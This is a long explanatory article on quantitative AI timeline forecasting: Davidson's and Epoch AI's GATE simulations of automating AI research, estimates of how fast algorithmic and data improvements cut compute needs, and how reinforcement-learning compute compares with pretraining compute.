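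When the model came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, went further and set the requirement to 3e29 FLOP, the figure he had in mind almost two years earlier when he wrote a story about how AI would develop. He also reduced the gap to 100 and optionally doubled the returns to software research, which he considered closer to the historical evidence. In the resulting run, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028. His requirement lies between Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon anchors, so it assumes much more efficient learning than Davidson's.

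The table compares these settings with three single runs that Davidson published. The figures for 20% and 50% of tasks follow from the code's rule for spacing the curve.

| Requirement for AGI (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Gap | 20% of tasks | 50% of tasks | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3e29 (Kokotajlo) | 100 | 3e27 | 2e28 | 2028 (runaway progress) |
| 1e33 | 1,000 | 1e30 | 2e31 | 2038 |
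| 1e36 (Davidson's best guess) | 10,000 | 1e32 | 5e33 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 1,000,000 | 1e33 | 4e35 | 2050 |

Davidson and Kokotajlo both put the requirement in by hand, and the simulation turns it into a date. In Davidson's three runs, each extra OOM delays full automation by about two years. For a requirement of 1e36, he gets a date six years earlier than with Cotra's method, mostly because partly capable AI speeds up research and increases the money available for chips. This difference depends on the gap, since a wider gap means that AI starts helping sooner.

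Davidson's calculation used observations of real AI systems in only one place. He discarded and redrew any random sample which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 OOMs. He did not adjust the AGI requirement, because Cotra had already made a similar adjustment to hers.

AI could readily automate 20% of software and hardware research by late 2026 in only one in ten of Davidson's simulations, and the median year for reaching that level was 2036. If AI can do even 25% of AI research tasks, the low end of Kwa's guess for January 2026, it is ahead of more than nine in ten of those simulations, and Kokotajlo's 32% for 2026 looks much better. The comparison is loose, because Kwa is guessing, Davidson's tasks include chip design, and his definition also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who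 does the work. But it suggests that Davidson's thresholds for the early stages of automating research were too high, and a later rerun of his model with newer data also lowered them.

### What a critic found in the code

Under Davidson's rule for spacing the curve, raising the compute estimate for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest ones, as one critic found by reading the code. Suppose someone raises their estimate for the hardest tasks from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP but still thinks that 20% of tasks need 1e32. The gap grows from a factor of 1e4 to 1e7, and the code spaces the easy tasks by the same unit as the hard ones. The threshold for 6% of tasks, where investors wake up, therefore falls from about 5e30 to 5e29 FLOP, even though this person's view of the easy tasks hasn't changed. The wake-up then comes about 2.5 years sooner.

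The opposite case is just as odd. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP, and a new technique then makes the rest possible with hardly any more compute. The code bunches the compute thresholds for all tasks near 1e32, which delays the wake-up by three years and brings full automation forward by only a little over one year. When the critic rewrote the curve so that the thresholds below 20% no longer depended on the gap above it, the wake-up date stayed the same and full automation came 3.4 years earlier.

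According to the critic, Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably more bunched below it too. That is a reasonable default but not evidence, and this matters because AI first begins to speed up research in the lower part of the curve. Davidson also wrote that he expected the gap between roughly 1% and 20% of tasks to be at least about as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, but his own best-guess settings make it much smaller.

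The critic also objects more broadly to drawing conclusions from the model. Davidson argued that, for a given AGI requirement, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and helps to build the rest. This is true in the model when only the gap changes. In reality, whatever slows takeoff might also make it harder for AI to substitute for people, or make long thinking too expensive to sell. When the critic changed those settings along with the gap, the slower takeoff came with a later AGI. The relationship therefore depends on why takeoff is slow, which the model doesn't explain.

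A similar difficulty arises if automation creates jobs that AI cannot yet do, because performing all the tasks of 2020 would then no longer amount to full automation. Davidson suggested including the new tasks in the AGI requirement and assuming that unautomated tasks hold back growth more. The critic answered that the requirement would then depend on how many new tasks had appeared by the time AGI arrived, so users would have to forecast AI progress before they could use the model to forecast it.

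### GATE

Epoch AI later built a simulation with more economics and a simpler curve. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, describes an economy in which an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to make people as well off as possible over time. Davidson had assumed how fast investment would grow, and called those assumptions "hacky". In GATE, investment responds to what AI is expected to earn, and expanding the supply of chips quickly becomes very expensive.

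In GATE, a model can also make up for too little training compute by thinking longer. With the default settings, a model trained with a tenth of the compute a task requires can still do it by using 100 times as much compute per task. This works for training shortfalls of up to about 300-fold.

The curve starts with 10% of tasks already automated. Nothing more happens until effective compute reaches a starting point S, and from there the automated share rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale until it reaches 100% at the requirement T:

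automated share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log S) ÷ (log T − log S)

Here C is effective compute, including the benefit of longer thinking. Epoch AI took a rough central estimate for T of 10^36.5 FLOP (about 3e36) from Cotra's report, with a range from 1e33 to 1e41. It set S 55% of the way back, on a log scale, from T to the largest training run at the start of 2025, which it estimated at 5e25 FLOP. This puts S at about 4e30 FLOP, roughly six OOMs below T. Half of all tasks are then automated at about 1.6e33 FLOP, close to Davidson's figure.

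The agreement comes partly from a mismatch in units. GATE measures software efficiency relative to 2025, while Cotra's estimates assume 2020 algorithms, and Epoch AI's explanation of the 10^36.5 figure mentions no conversion. The same paper cites algorithmic progress of about 0.4 OOMs a year, or two OOMs over five years. At that rate, 3e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is equivalent to only 3e34 FLOP with 2025 algorithms, so GATE's default requirement may be about 100 times too high. At the much slower rate that Davidson assumed, it would be four times too high.

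GATE and Davidson's model both take their training compute requirement from Cotra's method, but only Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes both models as doing so. In GATE's equations, progress in chips and software depends on how much money the planner spends on research. AI speeds up this progress by making the economy richer, not by doing any of the research. GATE therefore has no separate threshold for automating AI research, and its requirement is for automating the whole economy.

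Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025) reports that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the current level, long before AI earns much. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the model reaches enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. But with the default settings, its planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. That is about 100 times the $200 billion that the paper takes as actual spending on computing, and Epoch AI calls it unrealistic. Any date from those settings therefore depends on a jump in investment that did not happen. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional on the assumptions and not as its own forecasts.

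GATE also leaves out a possible ceiling on the size of a training run. The paper cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training beyond a threshold between 1e28 and 1e31 FLOP. GATE's default settings allow software to become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025. A run of 1e31 FLOP would then give at most 1e35 effective FLOP, about 30 times short of the default requirement, and the model could make up the difference only by using about 1,000 times as much compute per task. With a ceiling of 1e28, the shortfall would be too large to cover with more compute per task, and full automation would never arrive unless the requirement were much lower.

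## How fast better software lowers the compute needed

A compute requirement stated in terms of a past year's methods becomes outdated as software improves. How outdated GATE's default requirement is depends on how fast software improved between 2020 and 2025. Researchers can rarely measure that rate directly, because companies seldom publish full-scale comparisons of old and new methods. Instead, researchers usually estimate how much of the rise in ability comes from larger training runs and attribute the rest to better software.

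### Following a fixed score

The simplest method is to pick a level of ability and track how much training compute models needed to reach it in successive years. In an early example from image recognition, described in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. The result depends on the score chosen. Software looks unimportant if the score is easy, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute, but it seems to account for almost all the progress if the score is hard, because old methods might have needed an enormous run to get there.

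Another difficulty is that few language models have both a known training compute and comparable scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives this as an example of how extrapolating from a few data points can give absurd results.

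*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), applies the method to models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI's analyst, Aaron Scher, drew a line through the models that needed the least training compute for their ability and found that the requirement fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This includes gains from post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers use reinforcement learning and other techniques. Epoch AI's survey of the literature lists his overall guess as 20 times a year, below the 60 in the title, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

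"Catch-up" means reaching a level that some other model has already reached. This is easier than reaching it first, because a company that is catching up can train on a stronger model's output and already knows which methods worked. MIRI's rate therefore helps estimate how quickly the compute needed to match an automated researcher would fall once one existed, but it probably overstates how quickly the compute needed to build the first one is falling.

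### Fitting ability, compute and date together

The other observational method fits a formula to many models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) does this with more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, lets each parameter and each token of data count for more every year at a steady exponential rate, and finds the rates that best match the results. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, which people usually round to three. The estimate covers only pretraining and ends in 2023. Epoch AI's recalculation keeps the central value of three times a year but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times.

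Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a broader measure of ability. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. Epoch AI now uses the same approach for the ECI. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, on the assumption that each generation used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose by about 0.30 a year. A year of better software was therefore worth as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

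The least certain part of the estimate is k. The second Llama generation gives a k of 0.20 and software progress by a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a factor of 20. A lower k means that compute contributes less, so the calculation attributes more of the improvement to software. With statistical error included, the estimates range from a factor of 1 to 50 a year. The central figure therefore depends heavily on a dozen models from one company, and Ho and colleagues (2025) are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result.

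Parker Whitfill raised a more basic objection to the 2024 estimate, which assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. Some have much better methods and data than others, and this may be related to how much compute they use. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula attributes some of the gains from software to compute. If they use less compute, it attributes too much to the passage of time. Whitfill argued that the error could go in either direction and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower, which would make the halving time six years instead of eight months. However, a later paper by Whitfill and two colleagues gave a higher estimate of three times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

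Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, calls the objection potentially devastating. He also made the guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's newsletter, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It is higher than his published estimates partly because it covers post-training, which they mostly miss. Other kinds of evidence support the lower part of his range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad knowledge test, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about four times a year in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a study of falling prices for AI models that gives about three times a year.

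### Testing old and new designs side by side

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could have made software ten times as efficient each year. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's software would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He suggests that some methods may save more compute the larger the training run, that much of the gain may come from better data, or both.

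Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the first explanation in a controlled experiment. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the standard before 2017. They trained both on the same web text at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 11 million for LSTMs, all tiny by current standards. They then measured how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss.

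The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to match the loss the transformer reaches with 1e15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match the loss it reaches with 3e16 FLOP. The ratio grew because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. In the fitted curves, excess loss is proportional to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

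Most other changes helped by the same small factor at every size. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later refinements to the transformer, the resulting model needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Testing the refinements one at a time and multiplying the results would have suggested 3.4 times. Estimates that combine the gains each inventor claimed may therefore be too high.

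The other gain that grew with scale came from a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the scaling law, without training models to compare the two rules. The calculated gain is close to nothing at 1e20 FLOP and almost tenfold at 2e23 FLOP.

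They then extended their curves to the largest training runs of each year and added an estimate from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, at a scale of about 1e23 FLOP. The two changes whose benefits grow with scale accounted for 89% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is about a third of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the 2024 paper.

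The figure of 2.23 depends on extrapolating to 1e23 FLOP, five OOMs beyond the largest transformer run, which used about 1e18. The largest LSTM run used less than 1e17. A revised version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues also varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to about 36,000 times, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. The yearly rate is fairly insensitive to small errors in the slopes, but it would change more if the curves bent above 1e18 FLOP. Better tuning of the LSTMs could also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale transformers.

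An earlier test supports the same conclusion. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports that three changes that work at any scale together cut the compute needed for a small version of GPT-2 by a factor of about 3.5. He contrasts this with gains of 10 to 50 times from the transformer at large scale. But he took the larger figure from the literature, so this is weaker evidence than runs at several sizes.

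### Why training compute and efficiency do not simply multiply

Effective compute equals physical compute multiplied by a method's efficiency only if that efficiency is the same for runs of every size. If the efficiency gain grows with scale, a bigger run also changes the efficiency figure, and the result depends on which older method is used as the reference.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that use more compute each year but no new ideas. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at exactly twice that of an ordinary transformer without mixture-of-experts. A forecaster who used the LSTM as the reference would mistake the effect of bigger budgets for steady algorithmic progress, and would wrongly expect efficiency to keep growing if budgets stopped rising.

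Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency depended on larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM between 2017 and 2025, a period in which training runs grew. If training runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Forethought adds that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of scale because they treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. One study found a 7-fold gain at 1e22 FLOP and another found a 20-fold gain at 1e20, and in both the gain kept growing with compute.

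*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the idea to its extreme. In its alternative model, better algorithms raise ability in proportion only while there is enough training compute to make use of them, and beyond that point they add nothing until compute increases. The paper says that Gundlach and colleagues showed "conclusively" that the simple product is wrong. That is too strong, because their experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP. But if the alternative model is close to the truth, a forecaster cannot assume that software will make up for a slowdown in training compute.

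Some evidence also counts against the extreme case. Ho points out that AI improved over the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if gains depend on scale. Davidson has argued that researchers might find improvements that work at large scale by extrapolating from small experiments. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, so access to large amounts of compute still matters.

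### How much of the gain comes from better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what is counted as better algorithms is better data. As Ho summarises the argument, developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered, often AI-generated text aimed at the skills they want. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data. Calculations that attribute to software any progress compute cannot explain count these data improvements as better algorithms.

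In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which directly tested how much better text and better model recipes reduce the compute needed. They took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with combinations of the two using 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP. Loss cannot be compared fairly across different texts, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute.

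Switching both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44 times. Patel and Han conclude from the benchmark scores that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, but the combined gain suggests that they overlap a good deal, as the transformer refinements did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

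Patel and Han give several reasons why their yearly rate is about half the usual figure of three. Some methods help only in larger runs or with longer texts. They left out synthetic (model-generated) data and new material from human experts. They also used easy general tests, and different data would probably have done better on a programming test. The result is best read as a low estimate for part of the process.

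It is also unclear how much of the data gain remains at the scale of a leading company's training run. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, while a large one can learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of mediocre text. Forethought cites a study finding that filtering helps at small scale but becomes harmful with enough compute. If so, data gains would shrink as training runs grow, while the transformer's advantage increases. Filtering also draws on a limited stock of web text, so developers cannot repeat past gains indefinitely without new or synthetic data.

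### Restating a requirement from an earlier year

The table divides Davidson's 1e36 FLOP by the software gain since 2020, using each estimate as if it applied throughout 2020–2026.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | 1e36 FLOP in 2020 terms, restated for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's conservative assumption | 1.3x | 2e35 |
| Patel and Han, pretraining at up to 1e19 FLOP | 1.57x | 7e34 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 1e23 FLOP | 2.23x | 8e33 |
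| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1e33 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), combined benchmarks | 6x | 2e31 |
| Ho's guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, all training | 10x | 1e30 |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16x to 60x | 6e28 to 2e25 |

Cotra, like Davidson, used a rate well below most of these. The two ends of the table are ten OOMs apart, more than the distance between most of her anchors. The top of MIRI's range can't be right here, because it would put the requirement for AGI at 2e25 FLOP. That is below the 5e25 that Epoch AI estimated for the largest training run at the start of 2025, and no model of that size could do all cognitive work. Either the rate does not apply to a system that nobody has built, or the starting estimate of 1e36 FLOP was far too high.

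Dividing the requirement by the measured software gain is doubtful because gains can depend on the size of the run. Researchers have measured them on runs between about 1e15 and 1e26 FLOP, while the requirement refers to a run of 1e36 FLOP with 2020 methods, where the gain could be very different. For example, Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute saved by the change in 2022 from Kaplan's rule for balancing model size and data to Hoffmann's. At 2e23 FLOP, the formula gives a reduction by a factor of nearly ten. At 1e36 FLOP, it gives a factor of about ten million, which on paper would cut the requirement by seven OOMs.

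The 1e36 already includes those seven OOMs of savings, so subtracting them would be a mistake. Davidson's definition of 2020 algorithms allows experts two to five years to adapt their methods to the larger run, and they would almost certainly have found the better balance in that time. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to any fix that mainly makes very large runs work properly. Observational rates include all such fixes, so applying them in full to a requirement like this one counts some progress twice.

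This is a reason to use a rate below Ho's tenfold a year when converting Davidson's or Cotra's figures. The experiments are a poor guide to the lower end because they leave out post-training and most synthetic data. A range of three to ten times a year is defensible, and the lower half is more likely to suit requirements that already allow for tuning. Even with this narrower range, a requirement of 1e36 FLOP in 2020 terms could be anywhere from 1e30 to 1e33 actual FLOP in 2026.

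## Pretraining compute and reinforcement-learning compute

Most measurements of software progress cover only pretraining, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning (RL). This omission hardly mattered until 2024, since developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. RL has since become a large part of some training runs, and a FLOP of RL does not have the same effect on ability as a FLOP of pretraining. Two models with the same total training compute can therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between pretraining and RL.

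### How each stage spends compute

In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text in turn and gets a correction after every one. A common rule of thumb is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9e24 FLOP.

In RL, the model has to produce something before it can learn. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a model was given 48 maths problems at a time and attempted each one 16 times. A program checked the answers, and the training procedure adjusted the model to make successful attempts more likely. On programming tasks, an attempt can be a whole working session. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, describes a model that searches a codebase, edits files and runs commands, sometimes taking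 hundreds of actions, and receives a reward at the end for correct and concise code.

A single RL reward for a long attempt carries much less information than pretraining's correction at every token. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates the difference at more than 10,000-fold per FLOP. RL also leaves chips idle more often. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of RL takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining, so a company that divides its chip time equally between the two uses a third of its FLOP for RL.

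### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. According to the newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many useful tasks.

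Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to the RL techniques behind "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Around September 2024, developers found that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model that used to cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million and $2 million for the same performance, which cuts total compute about ninefold. Epoch AI treats the factor of ten as rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

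This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says OpenAI lacked time, chips for experiments and suitable training tasks. Running a large model through practice tasks is slow, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

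The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as that trend implied, so it does not show that pretraining had stopped working. Developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that 18 months of gains came entirely from later training. That would be strong evidence for RL, but other outsiders think o3 had a newer base model.

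Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. It thought developers would increase total training compute again once they had learned to use much more RL compute, and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

### How fast the RL share has grown

The clearest public figure, from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, is a tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. OpenAI did not publish the absolute amounts, and Epoch AI considers the public data on post-training compute too limited to fit a trend. The table lists what is known or estimated about individual models.

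| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate from reported chip time |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek |
| o3 (OpenAI) | about 10% | Ord's illustration |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% | xAI's launch chart, as Ord reads it |

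The low figures for Microsoft's and Nvidia's models are misleading because both companies first trained them on reasoning written by other companies' models. DeepSeek's figure is more useful but also disputed. Ege Erdil estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter that RL for R1, the sister model of R1-Zero, took about 6e23 FLOP, or 20% of pretraining. DeepSeek later reported using 100,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, which could not have supplied that much compute in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, even at full speed. At the 5% to 20% of peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for RL, those chip-hours would have supplied between 2e22 and 7e22 FLOP, about 1% or 2% of pretraining. Erdil's figure is probably too high, unless R1 needed far more RL than R1-Zero.

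Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company increased RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says 85% of the compute went into its own additional training, which included further pretraining on code as well as RL. The same split may not suit a company starting from scratch, because Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already pretrained. For its next model, Cursor is training a much larger system from scratch, with ten times the total compute.

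RL compute cannot keep growing tenfold every few months once it is a large part of total training compute. Epoch AI expected it to catch up with pretraining compute within about a year and then to grow only as fast as total training compute, which it estimated was growing about fourfold a year.

### How ability rises with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public experiment, using more than 400,000 chip-hours in all and up to 100,000 in a single run. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and measured how often it solved problems they had held back. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

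success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for their best recipe, which means a run gets 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, so another tenfold increase would add almost nothing.

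Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the remaining 50,000. But the ceiling applies to one model, recipe and set of problems. Doing the final calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Letting the model think for longer also raised it, as did using a larger model, which passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This suggests that pretraining and RL help each other, but Khatri and colleagues left a formula for their combined effect to future work.

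Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how RL compute compares with compute used to answer each question. On AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, 100 times more RL compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times more compute per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%, nearly twice the gain. He concluded that 10,000 times more RL compute raises scores about as much as 100 times more compute per answer. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000 times.

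To compare RL with pretraining, Ord needed one more step. Other researchers had estimated that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more compute per answer. Combining the two gives

100x pretraining ≈ 1,000x compute per answer ≈ 1,000,000x RL

so each OOM of pretraining is worth about three OOMs of RL. RL was nevertheless a bargain at first, because it started so small. If RL is 1% of pretraining, ten times more of it adds only 9% to the bill. Once the two are equal, ten times more RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that developers could afford perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase.

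Ord acknowledges that he read these slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that better methods can change the slope a great deal. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe gained more than twice as much per OOM as an older standard one, and OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it was a tiny part of the cost. If the slope doubled, an OOM of pretraining would be worth only 1.5 OOMs of RL. Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the true rate, and the Khatri experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's runs.

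*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) was the first controlled study of pretraining and RL together. Shen and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles. They varied pretraining compute from 6.5e16 to 6.5e19 FLOP and RL compute from about 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP. Within these ranges, the success rate rose by a fixed amount for every OOM of RL compute, and the runs were too short to reach a ceiling. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more pretraining data gained more per OOM of RL compute. The same pattern appeared on maths with a language model of 1 billion parameters.

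They then calculated the best way to split a fixed budget. The best RL share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, close to what Ord's exchange rate implies. If ability rises linearly with the logarithm of each kind of compute, the best split is proportional to the two slopes. Ord's rate, at which an OOM of RL is worth a third as much as an OOM of pretraining, gives an RL share of 25%, and Epoch AI's doubled slope gives 40%. The agreement may be a coincidence, since one estimate comes from chess puzzles and the other from OpenAI's models. But neither calculation supports putting nearly all additional compute into RL.

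### Does RL create ability or draw it out?

A computer can check much of the work in AI research, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a change to a training program lowers the loss. This is the reason for thinking that RL could produce an automated coder with less compute than pretraining would need, and Cursor's models are the best public evidence for it. Cursor reports that Composer 1.5 kept improving on its internal coding benchmark as RL increased 20-fold, with the largest gains on difficult tasks. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding index run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The ranking supports the claim that this kind of training works, but it doesn't show how much of the result came from RL and how much from the strong model Cursor started with.

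Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) sets out the opposing view that RL may mostly draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. One group matched RL-trained models by fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples of reasoning, which would be surprising if RL taught models much that was new. Another group let models attempt each problem many times and counted a success if any attempt was right. The RL-trained models did better with a few attempts, but the pretrained models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, and the crossover point moved lower with more RL. Nesov inferred that the pretrained model's score at that point might be an upper limit on the score RL could reach.

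Newer evidence is mixed. In the chess experiments, RL greatly improved success on a single attempt but barely changed the success rate over 16 attempts for larger models, as Nesov's argument would predict. On hard puzzles, however, it also raised the probability of correct moves that the model had previously rated below 5%, along with that of some wrong moves. Cursor found that success rates on one attempt and over several attempts both rose during RL on programming tasks. This is a company's report on its own model, but programming is the kind of work that matters here.

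The distinction also matters less for long tasks than it may seem. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the pretrained model gets each one right 90% of the time. It finishes the task about once in 200 attempts. If RL raises the rate per step to 99%, the model succeeds about 60% of the time, even though it could already do every step. A programmer would see this as a large new ability. Skills that the pretrained model almost never shows, such as choosing a good research direction, are a harder case because RL would have to find something new.

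Ord argues that further gains from RL will take a lot of compute, not that they will stop, and his curves keep rising after RL compute equals pretraining compute. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found are a better reason to expect gains to stop, but only if developers keep the same model and the same tasks.

### The supply of tasks and text

RL needs problems that are hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that every attempt fails. Khatri and colleagues dropped problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, since easy problems use compute and teach almost nothing. They trained repeatedly on a set of about 53,000 problems. Cursor never trains on the same problem twice and shifts towards harder ones as training goes on. With that approach, using more compute requires a steady supply of new and harder tasks. Epoch AI names this supply as a possible limit,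 because people may struggle to find, write or generate enough tasks. Part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's data spending already goes to practice environments for RL.

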